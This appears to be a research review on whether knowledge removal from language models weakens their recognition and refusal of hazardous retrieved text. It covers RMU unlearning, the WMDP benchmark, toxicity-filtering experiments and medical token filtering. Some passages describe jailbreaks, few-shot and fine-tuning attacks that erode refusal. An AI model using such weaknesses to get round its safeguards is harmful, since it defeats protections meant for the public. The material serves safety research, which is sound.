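# Whether removing hazardous knowledge weakens a model's ability to recognize and refuse hazardous retrieved text

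## What knowledge removal, refusal and screening are, and why they may conflict

Knowledge removal covers any method that leaves a language model without knowledge of a chosen subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, so that the model can give little help to someone who means harm. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many run separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They combine these measures, hoping that one will block what another misses. Once a model can search the web, though, removal may weaken refusal, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may not recognize hazardous text about it.

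Suppose a developer has removed most knowledge of virology from a model with web search, and a user asks it for recent research on a particular virus. The search returns a scientific paper, part of which describes how the virus could become more dangerous, and the model must either summarize the paper or decline. The model needs little knowledge of virology to summarize the paper because it has the text, but it may need much more to judge whether the summary would be dangerous.

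### Two ways to remove knowledge

Data filtering happens before or during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer deletes or masks text on the unwanted subject, called the forget domain, and keeps everything else, called the retain domain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied filtering to models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strict version removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of technical terms, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless.

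Developers can also filter single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared loss masking with token removal. Loss masking keeps the unwanted tokens in the context but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces them with a blank placeholder. Rathi and Radford point out that loss masking may therefore leave the model with some representation of what the tokens mean; token removal should leave less. They used medicine as a proxy forget domain because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

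Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the subject and changes its weights until it no longer produces the knowledge. The method that recurs most in this literature is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. RMU works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, and minimizes this quantity:

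$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

$M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations of the edited and original models at one chosen layer on token $t$. The text $x_f$, of length $L_f$, is hazardous text from the forget domain, and $x_r$, of length $L_r$, is ordinary text. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot easily process. The right-hand term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

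Nothing in RMU's formula trains the model to refuse hazardous text or to reply to it in any particular way. The training only makes the model process such text abnormally. A model trained on filtered data, by contrast, has seen little or no such text.

### Refusal training, retrieval and screening

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) using harmful requests paired with refusals. Li and colleagues call this the primary safeguard against malicious use. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so a user can still extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal. A model without the knowledge can reveal much less when jailbroken, so a developer might want both knowledge removal and refusal training. Combining filtering with safety training is now ordinary practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for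 example, describes filtering the pretraining data and then doing a separate round of safety training, although the filters it lists target sexual content and personal data, not weapons.

In retrieval, a search or database tool copies documents into the model's context, the text it has available while it writes. This does not change the model's weights, but it can supply knowledge the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied this way.

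A hazard classifier is a model or component that labels text as hazardous or not. It can check a user's prompt before the generator (the model that writes the answer) receives it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, describes this as one natural point of intervention. The classifier can also check the finished answer or, in a system with search, each retrieved document. A separate classifier may have hazardous knowledge that the generator lacks. Developers who filter a training set usually have such a classifier already, because they needed some way to select the documents to delete.

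A linear probe is a research tool for testing whether a model's activations carry particular information. A researcher records the activations while the model reads labeled texts, then fits a weighted sum of them that predicts the label, for instance medical or not medical. If the sum also predicts the labels of new texts, the activations carry that information. The model may not use the information when it answers, so a good probe result is weak evidence about refusal.

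### WMDP, the stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Most experiments on removing weapons-related knowledge test for that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

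The WMDP benchmark is a proxy for hazardous knowledge because publishing questions about how to build weapons would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general biology, which is harmless and which a model should keep; instructions for a bioweapon, which are too dangerous to publish; and a level between them, which includes expert virology. WMDP's questions come from this middle level and cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or forms part of the truly dangerous knowledge. To test the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP measures knowledge, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

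RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, but its accuracy dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

Li and colleagues hold that a low WMDP score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove the model dangerous, since building a weapon also takes reasoning over many steps. Guessing can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, so they built stricter subsets to address this.

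The usual way of scoring WMDP cannot detect refusals, because it compares the model's scores for the letters A to D and takes the highest as its answer. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) still uses this method. A fall in WMDP accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model would decline a hazardous question, invent an answer or summarize a paper on the subject. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also warns that if the only test is whether the right answer disappears, unlearning may have led the model to make up answers, or a refusal may be hiding knowledge that is still intact.

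### The worry as an argument

The suspected conflict between removal and refusal has four premises.

1. A model refuses hazardous text only if it has, in effect, classified the text as hazardous. (Empirical.)
2. This classification draws on what the model knows about the subject. (Empirical, and the main point of dispute.)
3. Knowledge removal takes that knowledge away. (True by definition for the facts a developer targets; empirical for whatever else the classification uses.)
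4. Retrieval restores the hazardous content without restoring the judgment. (Empirical in both halves.)

If all four premises hold, a model without the knowledge will recognize and refuse hazardous retrieved text less reliably than the same model with its knowledge intact. The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, but each premise is less certain than it looks.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word. A refusal can therefore come from very shallow cues, and the claim that it needs a classification is too strong. In the virus case, the model might even refuse because of the user's question, before any search.

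How much knowledge a model needs to recognize hazardous text probably depends on the text. A reader with no biology can see the problem in a paper whose abstract states that the work made a virus more dangerous, but only someone with training will notice the same finding in a table of mutations under a neutral heading. The concern that removing knowledge weakens screening is therefore strongest for documents that don't signal the danger in plain language.

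Removal may take away less knowledge than the argument requires. A model can fail expert questions on virology and still retain the common knowledge that some virus research is dangerous. Removal may also take away more than the argument requires, as RMU's collateral losses in harmless virology suggest. The argument also assumes that retrieval restores the hazardous content but not the model's judgment about it. O'Brien and colleagues have shown that retrieval restores the content. The claim about judgment is harder to establish, since a retrieved paper often carries its own cues, such as a discussion of biosafety.

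Unlearning can also weaken refusal for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) tested gradient-ascent unlearning, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, on small Qwen models that had learned a secret. Unlearning made the secret harder to extract, but it also destroyed the refusal behavior that safety training had installed. Such a model might still recognize a hazard but no longer refuse it.

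### Three abilities that can fail separately

"Recognizing and refusing" covers three things that experiments measure in different ways. Domain recognition is identifying that a text belongs to the forget domain. Hazard discrimination is distinguishing dangerous from harmless material within that domain. The decision to refuse is the model's choice, based on those judgments, of whether to respond.

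In the virus case, domain recognition fails if the paper refers to the virus only by a strain code and the model treats it as routine genetics. The model then doesn't assess the paper's danger as virology or decide whether to refuse it on that basis, even though it might correctly rank two papers by danger and refuse the worse one if told they were virology.

A model can also recognize virology and be willing to refuse dangerous virology, yet be unable to tell this paper from a survey of vaccine uptake. It will then treat both alike, and either summarize the dangerous paper or refuse to help a public-health worker with the survey. Distinguishing hazardous from harmless work is the hardest of the three abilities to secure because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) stresses, the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure in such a field. The *International AI Safety Report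 2026* (2026) adds that whether data is harmful depends on context, which no list of terms can capture.

Finally, the model may recognize the paper as dangerous and summarize it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give good reason to think this happens. They examined the internal states of three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its state at the first position still resembled its state for harmful requests it refused, but at the second position it resembled the state for harmless requests it accepted.

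Zhao and colleagues then gave the models harmless requests, added a question such as whether the request could cause harm, and artificially shifted the activations. Shifting them along the direction associated with harmfulness tended to change the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the direction associated with refusal left it at no. The two directions therefore have different effects, and a model can judge a request harmful without refusing it. The experiment used blunt requests typed by a user and models that had kept their knowledge, so it supports separating judgment from refusal but provides little evidence about whether the judgment survives knowledge removal.

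### Where the worry came from

Jeff Wu's blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) is an early statement of the general idea, using the example of a language model that should oppose racism. A developer could filter racist documents out of the training data, but a user could still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the model's response would depend on how it generalized from other essays. Wu preferred to keep the documents, use pretraining to teach the model knowledge, and use fine-tuning to teach it to argue against the thesis. In what he called a very imperfect analogy, he wrote that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter the child from it.

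He conceded that fine-tuning is harder, since it needs good data, probably human labor, and difficult decisions about what the model should do. But he expected filtering to work less well as models improved, because a better model would infer the intent behind a racist essay without having seen anything like it.

That forecast is in tension with the worry about retrieval, because a model that can reconstruct racist reasoning from ordinary text might well recognize it too. Filtering would then fail to remove the ability but leave recognition largely unharmed. Racism is also a poor match for virology, since a model can piece together a prejudice from everyday language far more easily than an experimental result. Wu did not discuss weapons or search. Rathi and Radford later cited him for the idea that a model may need to know undesired material to respond to it properly.

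Others made the point about recognition more directly, though still mostly about offensive text. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey, said rigorous filtering has drawbacks as well as benefits, citing the argument that exposure to offensive text makes a model more versatile at tasks like detecting hate speech. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) argues that filtering limits a model's ability to understand and reason about high-risk content. Experiments on toxic language gave these claims some support. Lee and colleagues have since applied the idea to biology, arguing that the better a model knows the answers it must withhold, the more precisely it refuses.

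### Refusing whatever is unfamiliar

However, a model may not need to understand a hazard to refuse it. Rathi and Radford argue that after filtering, refusal training only requires the model to distinguish material like what it has seen from material it has not, which is much easier than judging harm. Their experiments support this for medicine as a whole. The same approach would not work for toxic language, because its words also appear in harmless text and are already familiar to the model.

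O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish propensities from knowledge. They speculate that a model needs exposure to bad examples to resist a propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, but that filtering can durably suppress precise scientific knowledge. They may well be right about suppression, but that does not settle what happens when a search result supplies the missing knowledge, because whether the model passes it on depends on its propensities.

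A model that refuses all virology because it is unfamiliar would also decline the vaccine survey along with the dangerous paper. Some developers might accept that for a narrow subject, but few would for medicine or computer security. Refusing the unfamiliar is even less reliable with retrieval. Rathi and Radford observe that, for their purpose, the model need only refuse questions it can't answer. In the virus case, the retrieved paper gives the model an answer, so the model would have to refuse because the text itself is unfamiliar.

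## Toxic language: what models lose when they are trained without it

Developers were filtering insults, slurs and obscenity out of training data well before they tried filtering out virology. Some of the earliest controlled evidence on what models lose from filtering is therefore about toxic language.

### Deleting toxic documents

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, C4 (a cleaned-up crawl of the web) and the Pile (which also includes books, code, research papers and other sources). They scored the documents with Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and deleted every document above a threshold. The mildest threshold removed about 2 percent of C4 and the strictest removed 39 percent.

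To test toxicity identification, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labeled examples and then scored it on new examples from the same dataset. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies, and ToxiGen covers subtle slights against minority groups. The other two test sets are the third and fourth rounds of DynaHate, an adversarial collection of hate speech. The score is the chance, in percent, that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

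They also measured how often the models wrote toxic text themselves. They skipped the fine-tuning for this test, sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and used the Perspective API to rate their toxicity. The last two columns below give the percentage chance that a prompt produced a toxic continuation.

| Pretraining data | Data kept (%) | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts |
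|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, unfiltered | 100 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.9 | 44.4 |
| Pile, strictest filter | 60.1 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 78.5 | 31.4 |
| C4, unfiltered | 100 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| C4, strictest filter | 60.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 19.8 |

On average, identification fell by 2.7 percent of its original value on the Pile and by 5.2 percent on C4. Toxic generation fell much further, by 31 percent on the Pile and 52 percent on C4, on a summary score that also includes prompts about gender, race and religion. The measured fall in generation may be somewhat too large, because the same classifier selected the documents to delete and scored the output.

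The loss in toxicity identification is real but modest, and very uneven. On C4, most of it comes from the two rounds of DynaHate, where scores fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points, while the ToxiGen score barely changed. Milder filters reduced scores by less than 2 percent on average. Some of those small losses could be noise, since Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames. But noise is unlikely to explain a drop of 8.6 points, or why identification on the Pile got worse with each stricter threshold.

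The strictest filter also deleted almost two fifths of the training data, which may have made the models worse at everything. This probably explains part of the drop in toxicity identification, because accuracy on unrelated question-answering tasks also fell, by an average of 2.7 percent with the strictest filter on C4. But the smaller amount of data can't explain all of it. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed low-quality text and kept only 46 percent of C4, toxicity identification improved by 1.8 percent. It also improved on all four test sets when they removed the least toxic 8 percent of C4, which left the remaining text more toxic on average. They recommend this inverse filter to anyone building a toxicity detector.

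Fine-tuning makes the result harder to apply to refusal. The filtered models still did worse after 10,000 steps of training on labeled toxic text, so later examples did not fully replace what pretraining had left out. But Longpre and colleagues measured how good a toxicity detector a developer could build from each model. They did not test whether the models would recognize toxicity without being told to look for it, or whether they would refuse anything. Their results therefore apply more directly to a hazard classifier than to a generator reading a search result.

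### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. (This Li is not the lead author of the WMDP paper.) They held the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion. They raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, twice on each mixture. Because every model saw the same amount of clean text, the design avoids the main weakness of deleting documents.

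They then asked the models, without fine-tuning them, whether texts from ToxiGen were toxic, and included four worked examples in the prompt. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose. This is somewhat better evidence about generators than results from a fine-tuned detector, although the prompt still specifies what to look for.

Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. They fitted one probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in both the model trained on C4 alone and the one trained on 25 percent 4chan data. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the 4chan model, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points (a 95 percent confidence interval). Li and colleagues emphasized the best heads more than the average, because the 4chan model had more heads whose probes reached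 high accuracy.

As a further check, they listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity. They counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the other. I think this is weak evidence because both lists consist mainly of word fragments with no obvious connection to toxicity.

The more striking result came from steering, which means shifting a model's activations while it writes. Li and colleagues pushed the activations of the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity, at three strengths. The table gives the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of what the models then wrote in response to ToxiGen prompts. It also gives their loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

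| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and its loss was much lower. Instructing the models to be respectful also worked slightly better on the model trained with 4chan data, which scored 29.07, compared with 32.12 for the clean model.

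The benefit peaked at 10 percent. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. With direct preference optimization, a fine-tuning method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity was 38.86 with no 4chan data, 26.88 at 15 percent and 29.34 at 20 percent. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but toxicity varied by less than two points. Li and colleagues expect developers to find their own figure by experiment and do not offer 10 percent as a general rule.

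Detection kept improving past 10 percent, up to 25 percent, the highest share tested. The turning point at 10 percent therefore applies to controlling what the model writes. On this evidence, a developer who cared only about recognition would have no reason to stop at 10 percent.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak attack with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of requests to the clean model and 82 percent of requests to the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 percent, a difference of 15 requests. This is weak evidence that better recognition can help a model resist harmful requests, but only when someone steers its activations to use that recognition.

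### Why a rare feature may be hard to pick out

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a network stores what it learns. A feature, such as toxicity or the topic of sport, often corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

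$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are unit vectors. The value is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them.

Suppose a network must represent sport, cooking and toxicity in only two dimensions. Sport and cooking are common in its training data, but toxicity is rare.

1. Training rewards the network for predicting typical text well, so it puts sport and cooking at right angles, where they can't interfere with each other.
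2. Toxicity has to go somewhere in between. Mistakes about it cost little because it seldom comes up, and it ends up 20 degrees from sport. The overlap is the cosine of 20 degrees, or 0.94.
3. A detector that reads the toxicity direction now gets a signal of 1 from a toxic post and 0.94 from a harmless post about football. A little noise is enough to confuse them.
4. Steering has the same problem. Subtracting one unit of toxicity from the football post also removes 0.94 of its sport signal, so the model loses track of the subject.
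5. If the developer adds toxic text, mistakes about toxicity become expensive. The network may then spread the three features evenly, 60 degrees apart. The football post gives a toxicity signal of only 0.5, and steering does less damage to it.

The drawback of this change is that sport and cooking, which did not overlap before, now overlap by 0.5. Any arrangement of three features in two dimensions leaves at least one pair overlapping by 0.5 or more.

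Li and colleagues tested the idea on a toy transformer with a four-dimensional internal state. They trained it on sequences from three simple generators, which together had 12 features to represent, and varied how much data one generator supplied. When that generator supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the average for the other features, around 0.8.

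The toy experiment supports the explanation well, but Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B itself. They inferred it from the probes and the steering, and the steering results fit the explanation only partly. If toxicity had a cleaner direction of its own in the 4chan-trained model, steering against it should raise that model's loss less. Yet strong steering raised the loss of the 4chan-trained model by 0.61 and that of the clean model by only 0.28. Perhaps the same nominal strength pushes the two models by different amounts. For any given reduction in toxicity, the 4chan-trained model does perform better.

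A simpler explanation is that a model trained on 4chan has learned more slurs and more ways to insult people. Li and colleagues remark that people are often toxic because they don't know the many forms toxicity can take. Greater knowledge and cleaner directions would both improve detection, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The difference matters for the dispute over knowledge removal because a short list of slurs might make up for a lack of examples but would not fix a tangled representation.

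### Deleting unsafe text or rewriting it

Neither experiment tested whether a model trained on filtered data refuses less. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and then fine-tuned it further on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal behavior even when it is unrelated to safety, so this last step tests how durable that behavior is.

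The measure was the share of harmful requests that a model complied with afterward:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0 |

Removing all unsafe text from the training data made the model five points more compliant. A difference in general ability can't explain the rise, because the two models averaged 42.8 and 42.7 percent on standard benchmarks. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never shown unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

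They instead had another language model rewrite the unsafe text so that it explained the danger or the history. One original was a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a bare caption. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong. Adding such text lowered compliance to ten points below the filtered model's and five points below that of the model trained on raw text.

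This doesn't prove that knowledge of harm produces refusal, because the rewritten texts contain moral commentary as well as information, and the refusals and moral education texts are effectively safety training. A model could learn caution from them without understanding the subject any better. The cleanest comparison, between raw text and text with a score of 0, shows an effect of only five points. Maini and colleagues also measured compliance rather than recognition, so the filtered model may have recognized the requests as harmful and answered them anyway.

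In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues kept unsafe text in the pretraining data and inserted a special marker throughout it, in addition to using rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent for an ordinary pretrained model trained with the marker only during instruction tuning. Attaching a warning to unsafe text during pretraining thus seems to produce a more durable response than introducing the warning later, although the first model was also trained on the other safety data.

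O'Brien and colleagues later attacked two of these models, one trained on raw data and one on filtered data, using a different set of harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks and considerably more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The two models again had about the same general ability.

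The few-shot experiment is the closest of these to retrieval, because the harmful text reaches the model through its context. But the resemblance is limited, because the examples show the model how to behave, whereas a retrieved paper gives it facts.

O'Brien and colleagues take these tests as support for their distinction between knowledge and propensities. The distinction is plausible, but the tests are weak evidence for it. Their biology models had four times as many parameters and no instruction tuning, and a different filter had removed a different kind of text from the training data. Any of these differences might account for some of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against extending the result from such small models to the largest ones.

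### From insults to virology

The drop that Longpre and colleagues found is a poor guide to domain recognition, because toxicity is mostly a way of using familiar words, while virology is a body of facts with its own vocabulary. A model trained without toxic documents still knows nearly all the words in an insult but lacks practice with how people combine them. A model trained without virology lacks the words too, and that may be enough to make a virology paper stand out, as medicine did for Rathi and Radford's filtered models.

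It is a better guide to hazard discrimination. Dangerous and harmless virology share most of their terms, much as a slur and a harmless remark can share most of their words, and in both cases the model has to draw a distinction it has seen few examples of. The entanglement explanation should also apply to virology, since the features in the toy experiment had no meaning and only their frequency mattered. A model trained on little virology is unlikely to develop separate directions for experiments that measure how a virus spreads and experiments that make it spread more easily. None of these studies tested this prediction on a technical subject.

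The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to hazardous knowledge. Even the strictest toxicity filter left plenty of text from which a model could learn what an insult is, such as mild rudeness and articles about racism, and the model could learn more from the labeled examples. But a model couldn't learn from everyday text which mutations in a virus matter. If a retrieved paper is dangerous because of such details, the loss in the model's ability to recognize the danger could be much greater than the few points seen with toxicity.

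The increase in compliance that Maini and colleagues found seems to me the least likely to transfer. They kept only text with a score of 0, which removed even slightly sensitive text on every subject. A developer who filters out virology leaves in crime reports, histories of war and arguments about ethics, so the model can still learn what harm is and why an assistant might decline to help with it. Steering also has limited relevance, because it controls what a model produces from its own knowledge, and a model trained without virology has little such knowledge until a search supplies it.

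Rewriting is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge than to toxic language. The lynching page could keep all its facts because only the framing was a problem. With a method for making a virus more transmissible, the facts are the problem, so a safe rewrite would have to leave out the method and keep the warning. It might say that certain experiments can help a virus spread between mammals and that laboratories restrict them for this reason. Such text would help a model recognize the hazard in a plainly worded abstract, but not in a table of mutations.

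## Recognizing a removed subject as a whole

Medicine, like virology, has its own vocabulary, so a model that never learned medicine might still notice that a text is medical. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can do this, and whether a developer can then train them to refuse medical questions. Their results are the main evidence against the worry that removing knowledge weakens refusal, because after this training, one kind of filtered model refused medical questions more often than a model that knew medicine.

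### What the filters took out

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford defined medicine as information that could be useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, neurology and virology. They did not count public health, epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy as medicine, so the filtered models could still learn about those.

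The three filters differ most on text that is only partly medical. For example, a web page about a polar expedition might have one sentence on how the ship's doctor treated scurvy. A document filter classifies the page as a whole, so it would probably keep all of it, including that sentence. Loss masking would leave the sentence readable, while token removal would blank out its medical words.

The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 percent of documents, while the document filter flagged only 18 percent for deletion. The document-filtered training data therefore still contained many medical words, scattered through pages about other things. The filter also removed harmless text, since only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

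Rathi and Radford measured how much each filter removed by estimating how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. This was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training compute for the largest token-removal model and about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

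After ordinary chat training, the three filtered models often gave bizarre answers. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three wrote about low temperatures. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masking model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the token-removal model described a kind of cell division. The document-filtered model came closer, writing about contaminated food.

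These models had lost enough medical knowledge to make the test fair. Their answers also suggest that they often failed to recognize medical questions as medical. A model that attributes botulism to peer pressure, for example, has mistaken the subject. If such a model can learn to refuse medical questions, it probably relies on something other than understanding them.

### Looking for medicine in the activations

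Rathi and Radford first tested domain recognition with linear probes. They trained a probe for each model on about two million labeled tokens, half of them medical, and tried different layers. Probes on the filtered models were only marginally less accurate than those on the unfiltered ones. The gap was widest for small models trained with token filtering and closed as the models grew.

These tokens came from a corpus that was about three quarters academic papers, in fields from medicine and chemistry to philosophy, and the rest web pages. The probe test, unlike the refusal test, therefore used text much like what a search returns. This makes it decent evidence that a filtered model's activations still separate medical papers from other papers.

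The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence that the model itself recognizes anything. The probes were trained to find medical tokens using two million labels, which may be enough to learn much of the medical vocabulary word by word. Even a network with random weights gives different words different activations, so a probe could pick out "catheter" even if the network had never been pretrained. Rathi and Radford compared their probes with the filter that had selected the medical tokens and was trained on four times as many labels. A probe on a random network would have been a useful second comparison, because it would have shown how much of the accuracy came from what the models had learned.

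### Training the models to refuse

The refusal test required the models to act on the distinction. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on two datasets. HealthSearchQA contains health questions that people often type into search engines, and the models learned to refuse these in one sentence. Alpaca contains general instructions, which the models learned to answer normally. They chose Alpaca because its sentences are structured much like those in HealthSearchQA, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two sets apart by style. They also removed the medical questions from Alpaca.

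They then gave the models new questions from both sets and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify refusals. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the loss-masking model refused them slightly less often. Neither refused notably more harmless questions than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones, so it had learned to refuse without reliably distinguishing the two.

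A doubled rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most about half of the medical questions, even after training on similar ones. The fine-tuning was evidently too light to teach it the rule fully. The experiment therefore compares how readily each model learns the rule from limited training, and the unfiltered model might well have caught up with more training.

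In a second version, the models learned to answer medical questions with a single special refusal token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did much better than the unfiltered model, and loss masking did about as well as the unfiltered model. Document filtering now did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model refused few harmless questions. If document filtering had left the model unable to tell medical questions from others, changing the form of the refusal should not have helped this much. The earlier failure may have had less to do with recognizing the subject than with the refusal sentences, whose ordinary words a small model might easily carry over into other answers.

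The advantage of token removal is the more reliable result, since it appeared in both versions. It may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, though. The models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and the questions were only a line long, so the medical word was usually easy to spot. A retrieved paper runs to thousands of words, and only a small part of it may be hazardous.

The fine-tuning also taught the models which subject to refuse. A developer who removes virology can do the same by pairing virology questions with refusals, so this isn't a flaw in the method. But the experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model would refuse virology questions after general safety training that never mentions virology. This harder question matters most when a developer filters out a hazard but forgets to cover it in refusal training.

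The harmless questions were also easy to tell apart from medical ones. A model could pass by answering a request for a poem and refusing a question about lung cancer. Rathi and Radford did not report how often the models refused biology questions. Biology is the subject closest to medicine, and token filtering had already made the models slightly worse at answering questions about it. A model that refuses whatever looks medical might refuse many cell biology questions too.

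### Trained and untrained tokens

Rathi and Radford call the improvement with token removal surprising, but argue that it doesn't contradict the earlier findings on toxicity. They suggest that a filtered model can take a shortcut by distinguishing tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't.

Suppose the refusal training includes a question about botulism, paired with a refusal, and a request for a cover letter, paired with an answer.

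1. The unfiltered model has well-developed representations of both subjects. It has to work out from the examples that botulism, lung cancer and blood clots belong together and that cover letters do not.
2. The token-removal model has rarely or never seen "botulism" in a medical sense, so the word produces unusual activations. So do the other medical words in the training questions.
3. Fine-tuning can therefore attach refusal to one common property, that the question contains something the model never learned to process.
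4. A new question about diabetic retinopathy has the same property, so the model refuses it, even if no training question concerned eyes.

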